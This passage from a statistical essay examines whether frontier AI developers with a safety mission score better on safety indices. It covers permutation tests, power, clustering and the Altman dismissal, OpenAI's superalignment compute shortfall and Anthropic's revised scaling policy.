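A regression on all nine firms seems to offer a way round this. It would predict each score from two yes-or-no features, American ownership and a safety mission:

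$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{American-owned} + c \times \text{mission}$$

The estimate of $c$ is 1.14, the same as the gap among the five American-owned firms, but the interval is now about 0.1 to 2.2, which excludes zero. None of the four foreign firms has a mission, so they provide no information about what a mission adds. They narrow the interval only because the regression assumes that scores vary equally within every group. The foreign firms' scores happen to lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the three American-owned firms without a mission. Averaging these spreads makes the American comparison look more precise than it is, so I would trust the wider interval.

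The same thing happens if we keep all nine firms in the permutation test but shuffle labels only within each country. None of the Chinese or French firms has a mission label, so shuffling within those countries changes nothing, which again leaves ten arrangements.

To adjust for a second confounder, we can also remove Google DeepMind and Meta, the two firms that can rely on advertising profits. That leaves only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The gap is 1.82, larger than any so far, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/3 and there is one degree of freedom. The 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 6.0, although no two firms can differ by more than 4.3 points on the grading scale. A list of ten or twelve firms wouldn't help much unless the extra firms included some that resembled Anthropic and OpenAI in country and funding but had no safety mission.

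A more even division of firms would allow the permutation test to reach a smaller p-value. *Group Comparisons*, an online statistics chapter, lists 6 ways to divide four cases into two equal groups, 70 for eight cases and 924 for twelve. Ten firms divided five and five would give 252, so the smallest one-sided p-value would be about 0.004. PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software, gives a much smaller example with two groups of two. Its test ignores the direction of the difference, so there are only three distinct outcomes and the p-value can't fall below 0.333.

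### Changing the labels

So far Anthropic and OpenAI have been the mission firms. As we saw, Google DeepMind is arguable. Someone might also count xAI, because its founder, Elon Musk, had warned about dangerous AI for years before he started it. A strict reader might keep only Anthropic. I don't want to settle who is right, only to see how much the result changes. These are the results for all nine firms:

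| Mission firms | Gap | 95% t-interval | One-sided permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | −0.2 to 3.3 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1.54 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 1/36 = 0.028 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 1/84 = 0.012 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 0.88 | −0.4 to 2.2 | 7/84 = 0.083 |

The first three gaps are practically the same, yet the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.012. In each of these rows the mission firms rank at the top, so the p-value is one divided by the number of possible labellings. It depends on how many firms share the label, not on how far ahead they are. Reporting only the p-values would suggest that the evidence gets nine times stronger when Google DeepMind and OpenAI are counted as mission firms alongside Anthropic.

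The last row differs because adding a low scorer to the mission group shrinks the gap itself, to 0.88. Seven of the 84 possible trios score at least as high as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. One of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, has a combined score of 5.61, just above the mission group's 5.59.

Among the five American-owned firms, the result depends even more on xAI. If we call it a mission firm, the gap falls from 1.14 to 0.20, and half of the ten possible labellings give a gap at least as large, so p = 0.5. If we leave xAI out and compare Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind and Meta, the gap is 0.81 and the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Reclassifying one firm can therefore remove most of the gap without any change in the evidence about how the firms behave.

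Dropping xAI is part of a leave-one-out check, in which we remove each firm in turn. Removing any of the others changes the gap less. Removing Google DeepMind instead raises the American-owned gap to about 1.5, because only Meta and xAI are then left in the comparison group. With all nine firms and the original labels, the gap stays between 1.35 and 1.73 whichever firm we drop. The p-value varies more, from 1/28 (0.036) if we remove a firm without a mission to 1/8 (0.125) if we remove Anthropic or OpenAI.

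With four ways of labelling firms, and a choice between nine firms and five, a person with a preferred conclusion can usually find a version of the test that supports it. The normal protection is to fix the labels before looking at the scores. That is hard to do now, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had the joint highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, so anyone choosing labels has a good idea of what result each choice will produce. The p-value of 0.028 assumes that the labels were chosen first. I think the range of gaps across reasonable labels is more informative than any of the individual p-values. The gap runs from about 0.9 to 1.6 with nine firms and from 0.2 to 1.3 with the five.

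### How large would an effect have to be?

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. According to *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors when the estimate follows a bell curve. With few cases, the effect must be more standard errors than that, because the estimate of spread is also uncertain.

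Imagine the most favourable version of the problem, with ten firms, five of them with a safety mission, and no confounders. There are eight degrees of freedom. A result must exceed 2.31 standard errors to be significant, and for this to happen 80% of the time the true effect must be a further 0.89 standard errors above that, making 3.20. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5} = 0.63$ standard deviations. The true gap therefore has to be

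$$3.20 \times 0.63 \approx 2.0 \text{ standard deviations}$$

A gap of two standard deviations is huge. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen mission firm would outscore a randomly chosen rival 92% of the time. A gap of one standard deviation would still matter a great deal to a regulator, but a test on ten firms would detect it only a little more than one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 17 firms in each group, or 34 frontier developers in total.

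The real comparison is less favourable than five against five. With two mission firms against seven, and scores as variable as those in the index, the true effect must be about 1.4 grade points for 80% power. Among the five American-owned firms it must be about 2.2, which is more than the entire distance between Anthropic at the top and xAI at the bottom. (These figures are for the t-test. As explained above, the permutation test on five firms has no power at all at the 0.05 level.)

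The interval for the American-owned firms includes zero, but it also includes an effect of 2 points, enough to turn a D into a B, so the non-significant result doesn't show that a safety mission has no effect. There is too little information to conclude either that safety missions make no difference once country is taken into account or that the mission effect survives the adjustment. The two results don't conflict, even though only one is significant. The estimate moved by 0.4 points, and most of the change in the p-value came from having 10 labellings to compare instead of 36.

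### Why a significant gap is probably too large

When a test has low power, even a significant result can mislead. Gelman and Carlin describe two kinds of error. A type S (sign) error occurs when a significant estimate points in the wrong direction, for instance if mission firms appear safer although their missions made them less safe. A type M (magnitude) error occurs when a significant estimate is much too large or too small. They measure type M errors with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect.

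Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans, which found that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was significant (p = 0.015). But other research suggests that differences in the sex ratio are rarely more than about a percentage point. The standard error here was 3.3 points, so a difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant. Even if the true difference were a full percentage point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

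We can do the same calculation for the nine firms, using the formula in Gelman and Carlin's appendix and the standard error of 0.43 from the first interval. It requires a guess about the true effect, and they insist that this guess should come from outside the data under study. For sex ratios there was a large literature to draw on. For safety missions there is nothing comparable, so the best we can do is try several values:

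| True effect (grade points) | Chance of a significant result | Wrong sign, if significant | Average exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 21% | 6.7 times |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4% | 2.7 times |
| 1.0 | 48% | under 1% | 1.4 times |

The exaggeration arises because, with this standard error, an estimate must be at least 1.03 grade points to be significant. If missions raise a firm's score by 0.5, every significant estimate will be at least twice the true effect, and their average will be about 1.3. The observed gap of 1.54 is well within the range that such an effect can produce. Finding a significant result in a small comparison isn't a sign of unusual success, though people often treat it as one.

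An estimate with the wrong sign is less of a worry here, unless the true effect is close to zero. But the table assumes the estimate is right on average, which would be true only if nothing else separated the two groups. Confounders can shift the gap by the same amount every time, and calculations about chance can't detect that shift.

How far this applies to the 1.54 depends on why we are looking at it. If someone calculated the gap for every edition of every scorecard and reported them all, the individual estimates would be noisy, but chance alone wouldn't make them too large on average. The estimates we see are exaggerated when people mainly repeat the striking gaps. I think there is some of that in arguments about these firms, because a scorecard on which every firm scored about the same would give people little to quote. So I expect the true effect to be smaller than 1.54, even before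 allowing for country or other factors. How much smaller depends on what one believed beforehand, which one can state explicitly as a prior.

Daniël Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that type S and type M errors help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting results, although they may be useful for teaching. In a 2025 blog post, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, Lakens adds that the type S error is incoherent because its probability is either the false positive rate of a one-sided test or the false discovery rate. Andrew Gelman replied beneath the post that the calculations are valid and useful wherever people select results for significance. He rarely uses them in his own research because he rarely selects results that way.

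The critics' alternatives lead to much the same conclusion. One is to report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. This is 1.03 for nine firms, as already mentioned, and 1.67 for the five American-owned firms. Both are so large that a test could easily miss an important mission effect.

The other alternative is to test against the smallest effect we would care about instead of against zero. Suppose a funder would act only if missions raised scores by more than half a grade point. We subtract 0.5 from Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores and shuffle again. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now form a higher-scoring pair than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. That is just above 0.05, so the permutation test doesn't exclude an effect of half a point, although the t-interval, which started at 0.51, narrowly does. Nine firms are therefore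 too few to establish whether the effect is large enough for the funder to act.

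## Do many models, indicators and years make up for few firms?

One could try to make up for the shortage of firms by counting indicators, models or years instead. Nine firms with 37 indicators each make 333 cells, and SaferAI's twelve firms and 65 criteria make 780. Each developer has also released many models, and the Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index.

A firm has the same safety mission across all its indicators, models and years. We learn more about Anthropic from a second Claude model, but almost nothing about how another firm with a mission would behave. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, advise researchers never to use clusters finer than the level at which the treatment varies, which here is the firm.

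### Why a firm's average stops improving

Suppose we measure each firm $k$ times, and let $Y_{ij}$ be firm $i$'s score on measurement $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = a + bX_i + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $X_i$ is the mission label from before (1 or 0), and $b$ is the difference a mission makes. The term $u_i$ covers every other lasting feature of the firm, such as its country, managers and money. The term $e_{ij}$ covers anything peculiar to one measurement, such as an oddly worded test question. Their variances (squared standard deviations) are $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

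Now average the firm's $k$ scores. All of them contain the same $u_i$, so averaging leaves it untouched. The $e_{ij}$ are independent and partly cancel, which divides their variance by $k$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_i) = \sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

More measurements shrink the second term towards zero and do nothing to the first.

We can turn this into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. Let $r = \sigma_u^2/(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)$, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same firm. With $m$ firms,

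$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Economists know the denominator as the Moulton factor. It is the number of times larger the true variance is than the one we'd calculate by treating all $mk$ scores as independent. For ten firms, the formula gives:

| Correlation within a firm | 1 model each | 8 models each | 100 models each | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
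| 0.6 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If models from the same firm have a correlation of 0.6, 80 models from ten firms provide about as much information as 15 independent observations, and adding more models from those firms could never raise that number above $10/0.6$, or about 17. The increase from 10 to 15 improves only precision. The multiplier in a t-interval is still based on eight degrees of freedom, because there are still ten firms.

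For example, the Summer 2026 index gives 54 letter grades across six domains. If we convert them to numbers, subtract each domain's average, and allow for the mission gap, the correlation between two grades of the same firm is about 0.66. The 54 grades therefore carry about as much information as 12 or 13 independent observations. The standard error of the gap is 0.22 grade points if we treat the grades as independent, but 0.47 if we average each firm's grades first. Grading every firm on an unlimited number of similar domains would reduce the standard error only to about 0.45, because almost all of it comes from differences between firms.

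### Twenty models from ten firms

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested models from ten providers in May and June 2025. He wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and impersonation, and used software to generate 25 prompts per policy meant to provoke a violation. An AI rater marked each response safe or unsafe. After he dropped 24 prompts that the rater had scored inconsistently, 4,520 responses remained. A human who checked 226 of them agreed with the rater 93% of the time.

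Average scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. The 20 models differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.04), but no two models differed significantly after correction for the 190 pairwise comparisons.

Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to having only ten domain scores per model, and expects a larger evaluation to separate the models. He is probably right, but his own data may already be enough. His test treated the large differences between domains as noise, although every model faced the same ten domains. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A rough recalculation from his published statistics that first removes these domain differences raises the F statistic (the variation between models relative to the noise) from 1.68 to about 6.4. Two models about 21 points apart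 would then differ significantly even after the correction. So the lack of significant pairs in his test doesn't show that the models are about equally safe.

Adding models, indicators or years does not add firms. Models from the same provider had very similar scores. OpenAI's three scored between 83.1% and 85.5%, and Anthropic's two were 0.2 points apart. The within-provider correlation is about 0.9, so the 20 models provide only as much information as ten or eleven independent observations.

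Shuffling the mission labels shows how badly counting models instead of firms can exaggerate the evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's five models take five of the top six places, with Amazon's Nova Premier in third. There are 15,504 ways to give five mission labels to 20 models, and only four produce an average as high as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0003. But a mission belongs to a whole firm, and most of those shuffles give it to only some of a firm's models. If we average each provider's models and shuffle two labels among the ten providers, there are only 45 ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest averages, so the p-value is 1/45, or 0.022, more than 80 times the first one.

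### Counting publications

Research output looks like another way to get more data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The author had a Gemini model classify each title as safety, capabilities or other, then fitted a curve with a confidence interval to each firm's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's had risen slightly, and Anthropic's had clearly fallen. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023.

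The intervals show how precisely the posts and papers estimate each firm's share. If Anthropic had published 860 posts, its interval would be narrower, but the number of firms would be the same. The study also can't estimate the effect of a safety mission, because two of its three firms have one and the third is arguable. It has no firm that clearly lacks a safety mission to compare them with, and more posts from the same three firms wouldn't add such a firm.

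The count also has errors that more posts would not average out. OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on a company blog, while Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers, so the author discounts the difference between them. Anthropic publishes some safety research on a separate alignment blog. If the count missed those posts, Anthropic's share is too low, and adding more posts from the main site would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The author also notes that a short post and a year-long project each count as one publication.

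### What the extra data are good for

Repeated measurements do reduce measurement error. With a single test, one strange prompt could put a careful firm below a careless one. That is much less likely with several hundred prompts, so we can be fairly confident that Claude Haiku 3.5 followed those ten policies more often than Command R. This may be all that matters to someone choosing a model to build on.

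Another measurement helps more when the existing ones are noisy. If $r$ is 0.2, going from one model per firm to eight more than triples the effective sample. If $r$ is 0.9, the seven extra models per firm add only about one observation across all ten firms. It is therefore worth estimating $r$ from a few models per firm before testing dozens.

Extra indicators can also show which kinds of conduct differ, a detail that a single overall score would hide. In the Summer 2026 index, the mission gap is about 2.0 grade points for governance and accountability but only 1.2 for existential safety, where no developer scored above a D+. In the 20-model evaluation, no model scored above 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which score well elsewhere.

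These patterns could help test explanations. If missions work by making founders worry about catastrophe, we'd expect the largest gap in existential safety, but the index shows the smallest gap there. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because six of the nine firms got an F in that domain and could not score any lower.

Extra years would be most useful if a firm gained or lost a safety mission during them. We could then compare its conduct before and after, and use the other firms to allow for changes across the industry. Anthropic has had its mission since it began, so it has no earlier period to compare with. Ten more editions of the index would show how its conduct changed over time, but not how it would have behaved without the mission.

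### Methods for few clusters

Economists often face the same problem, for example when two states pass a law and the researcher has data on thousands of people in each. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) review the methods developed for it in *Inference with few treated units*. To show the problem with the standard method, they simulated 100 untreated units and a few treated ones, with no true effect, and ran a common t-test that estimates the spread of each group separately. The test was set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one 15% of the time with five treated units, 35% with two, and 84% with one.

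The test fails because two scores give very little information about the spread of the group they come from. Adding untreated units doesn't fix this, and MacKinnon and colleagues find that it can even make false alarms more common if the number of treated clusters stays small. They also reject a safe minimum number of clusters, because 20 can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 can be too few in bad ones.

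One solution is to estimate the spread among the treated units from the untreated ones, as the t-interval for the nine firms did by pooling the two groups. This assumes that both groups have the same spread. The permutation test relies on a similar assumption, and two mission firms are too few to check it.

Another method allows the spreads to differ but assumes that each mission firm's score is as likely to fall a given distance above its expected value as below it. We calculate how far each mission firm is ahead of the average of the others. If missions had no effect, each lead could just as easily have been a deficit of the same size, so we flip the signs in every possible combination and count how often the average lead is at least as far from zero as the one we observed. With two mission firms, the p-value can only be 0.5 or 1. Alvarez and colleagues note that the test needs at least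 six treated units to reject at the 5% level, and no list of frontier developers contains six safety-mission firms.

The wild cluster bootstrap is a popular alternative. It creates thousands of artificial datasets by randomly reweighting each cluster's residuals (the parts of the scores that the model doesn't explain), and compares the real result with the results from those datasets. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend some version of it for almost all clustered regressions. But Ritzwoller and colleagues say that with few clusters it appears to be valid only if the clusters are alike in rather restrictive ways. Alvarez and colleagues also show that, with few treated units and many untreated ones, it can amount to flipping signs, and in that case it would be little use with two mission firms.

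The most attractive methods for our purpose are designed for a few clusters with many observations in each, like ten firms with hundreds of scores, but they rule out the differences between firms that make the mission effect hard to measure. They assume that observations within a cluster are only weakly related, so that the average of enough observations is close to the right value. In the notation above, this means there is no $u_i$. A firm with a lasting character of its own, whether from its country or its chief executive, breaks the assumption.

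Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers to choose the method whose assumptions are most credible in their case, and to be open about those assumptions. For these firms, that probably means averaging each firm's scores and running a simple test on the averages. This looks less impressive than a regression on 780 scores, but it doesn't overstate how much information the data contain.

### When firms copy each other

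All these calculations wrongly treat firms as independent. For example, if four developers adapted Anthropic's early safety policy, the five policies are closer to one decision than to five.

There is also evidence that models from different firms fail in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different firms. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.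 This is only indirect evidence, because a model's wrong answers aren't the same as unsafe conduct by a company. Still, firms that train on much the same data and hire from one another are unlikely to make entirely independent mistakes about safety.

Even a modest correlation between firms' scores makes our estimate of how safe frontier developers are on average less precise. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two firms, ten firms give only as much information as $10/(1+9\times 0.2)$ independent firms, or fewer than four. But an influence that raises every firm's score equally doesn't affect the mission gap, because it cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

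Similarity between firms in the same group doesn't cancel out of the gap between groups. Because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the two mission firms share some of their early staff and ideas. If that gives their scores a correlation of 0.5 beyond what they share with the other firms, the two count as about 1.3 independent firms. The standard error of the nine-firm gap then rises from 0.43 to about 0.51 grade points, and the 95% interval widens to roughly 0.3 to 2.7.

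## What happened in the three episodes that most often decide the verdict?

With so few firms to compare, people often judge the effect of a safety mission by events inside a single developer. Three come up most often: in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, in May 2024 OpenAI closed its superalignment team, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. All three happened at firms with a safety mission, and critics cite them as proof that missions don't change anything.

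Bad behaviour alone doesn't prove that, because a developer without a safety mission might have done no better in the same position.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the push, according to Fortune (2024). Much of the company threatened to leave, and the vast majority of employees signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. Sutskever then posted that he "deeply regretted" his part. Altman returned in less than a week, and Sutskever and two other directors who had opposed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

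The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for the new board. OpenAI published only a summary of its findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The reviewers also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

More evidence came out under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner and McCauley testified about their decision to dismiss Altman. Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer, was asked in a video deposition whether she thought Altman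 was honest by the autumn of 2023. After a long pause, she answered "Not always", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for more than a year.

Others defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, the chairman, who joined the board after the crisis, said Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest.

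An advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so the verdict supports neither side of this argument. The testimony is more useful, but the lawyers asked about honesty and charitable promises, so safety came up only where it helped one of them.

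People who doubt that missions matter point mainly to how quickly the board lost. OpenAI's founders had given its directors the unusual power to dismiss the chief executive without the investors' consent. The directors used it on Sam Altman, and within days the staff had forced them to back down. Any later board would have good reason to doubt that it could remove him, even over an unsafe release. If a mission can't survive a conflict with employees and investors, it may affect a company's charter without affecting what the company does.

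The other side can reply that the dismissal would probably not have happened at an ordinary company. Directors who answer to shareholders have little reason to remove the head of a very successful start-up, and they would normally consult the main investors first. On this view, the mission did change conduct, by producing a board willing to risk the company's value. But ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives who mislead them, so this argument is weaker if the dispute was only about candour.

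Even if the mission did cause the directors to dismiss Altman, it may have made OpenAI less safe. Because the dismissal was reversed, Sutskever lost his seat on the board while he was leading the company's main team on controlling future AI. He might have kept the seat if the directors had never tried to remove Altman.

If Sutskever's examples of Altman's alleged lack of candor were mostly about skipped safety reviews or hidden risks, the board was acting on the mission. If they were mostly about rivalries between executives, the same thing could have happened at a company without a safety mission. Murati's reported evidence is of the second kind. She complained of constant panic and too many projects, and said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Reuters reports no complaint from her about safety. In 2023, however, she told staff that she didn't feel "comfortable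 about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI as capable as a person, according to an Atlantic article that Fortune (2025) cites. That could be a worry about safety, character or both.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account and the summary of the outside review may be compatible, though they seem to conflict, because a director can stop trusting what she hears about safety procedures without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Either the full review or the board's minutes would probably settle much of this.

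According to the Future of Life Institute, a board committee on safety and security now oversees the leadership's decisions about safeguards. If the committee has ever held back a profitable release against Altman's wishes, the board still has some form of the power that failed in 2023.

### The promise of 20% for superalignment

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power needed to train and run models).

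Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets it could ask for extra chips, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

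Kahn's sources say Murati was one of the executives involved in refusing the requests. This is also relevant to the board crisis, because it suggests her quarrel with Altman wasn't mainly about giving safety research more resources.

Sutskever never went back to work after the crisis, and OpenAI announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 14 May, according to Fortune (2024). That Friday he gave his reasons, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Fortune (2024) reports that by late August at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman.

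OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was then developing and less on theoretical ways of controlling future ones. So the team's members went to other groups, and a programme focused on current models replaced its long-term research. This could reflect an honest disagreement about which research works, or Altman and Brockman could have been presenting a cut as a change of approach.

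It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The team lasted less than a year, so the fact that it never came close to 20% proves a breach only if the promise meant 20% every year. But if OpenAI had still meant to deliver most of the compute later, it would hardly have disbanded the team that was going to use it.

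The case against a mission effect is stronger here than in the board crisis, because the dispute was clearly about safety. OpenAI itself had said the problem could threaten humanity, and it had chosen the 20% figure. According to the people who spoke to Kahn, it then kept refusing the team's requests while the team was far below that figure. Leike had worked there for years and was criticising his own employer in public. Departing employees also had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing their vested shares. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that the company had never enforced it, but it gave former staff a reason to keep quiet.

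A safety mission can have an effect even when the company breaks a promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team got 3% of OpenAI's compute, and that the same company without a safety mission would have given such research 1%. OpenAI would have fallen far short of its target and looked less honest than a rival that promised nothing and did less, but its mission would still have tripled the compute for this research.

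The mission probably also affected who worked at OpenAI. People like Leike join a company partly because it says it cares about controlling advanced AI, and they are more likely than most employees to protest or resign when they think it has stopped caring. Leike later joined Anthropic. If OpenAI's mission attracted researchers who then strengthened a competitor, some of the mission's benefit appears in Anthropic's score.

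Internal records could decide between these accounts, especially records of how much compute each research group requested and received each quarter. If every group had most of its requests for extra compute refused, the refusals reflect a shortage of chips. If the superalignment team had a much larger share refused than groups working on products, Leike's complaint is right. To estimate the mission effect, we'd also need to know how much Google DeepMind and Meta spent on similar research in the same months.

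The timing of the shortage also matters. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. If so, safety research at OpenAI depended more on Sutskever's standing than on the company's charter. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would suggest that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority. These people may also have talked to each other or to other reporters. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, TechCrunch heard a similar account from someone on the team, who may have been one of the people Kahn interviewed.

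### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place before going further. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and better protection against the theft of model weights.

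The commitment to pause followed from this scheme. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the 2023 version, in which Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

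Anthropic has revised the policy eight times:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced the safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broadened the exception for reckless competitors; allowed six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; divided the threshold for automating AI research into two |
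| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause; clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of risk reports |
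| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Kept the structure of version 3.0 |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now only recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also has to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

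Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially in biology, so crossing one didn't persuade governments or rivals to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. And one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds an argument about competition: if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

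Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks that nobody knows enough yet to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had already come to regret some of its own. Karnofsky has also written that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He had hoped they would become a minimum standard for regulation if governments took the risks seriously. But he acknowledges that giving up the implied promise of a unilateral pause is the biggest change in version 3.0.

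Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They value the risk reports because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

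Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the commitment, but he still calls it a broken promise because other people had relied on it. He cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had described the conditions for a pause as "very clear" when someone questioned them. Hubinger replies that he was describing what the conditions were and never said they couldn't change. Mowshowitz now treats the new commitments as statements of intent. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long pause that seriously hurts the company.

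Some of this disagreement is about how strong the old promise was. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause, so it was conditional in principle. The original clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Both exceptions depended on what someone else was doing, and neither clearly allowed Anthropic to reach a threshold first, which Mowshowitz says it is now willing to do. It therefore seems fair to call the old promise conditional, but version 3.0 still removed a substantial constraint.

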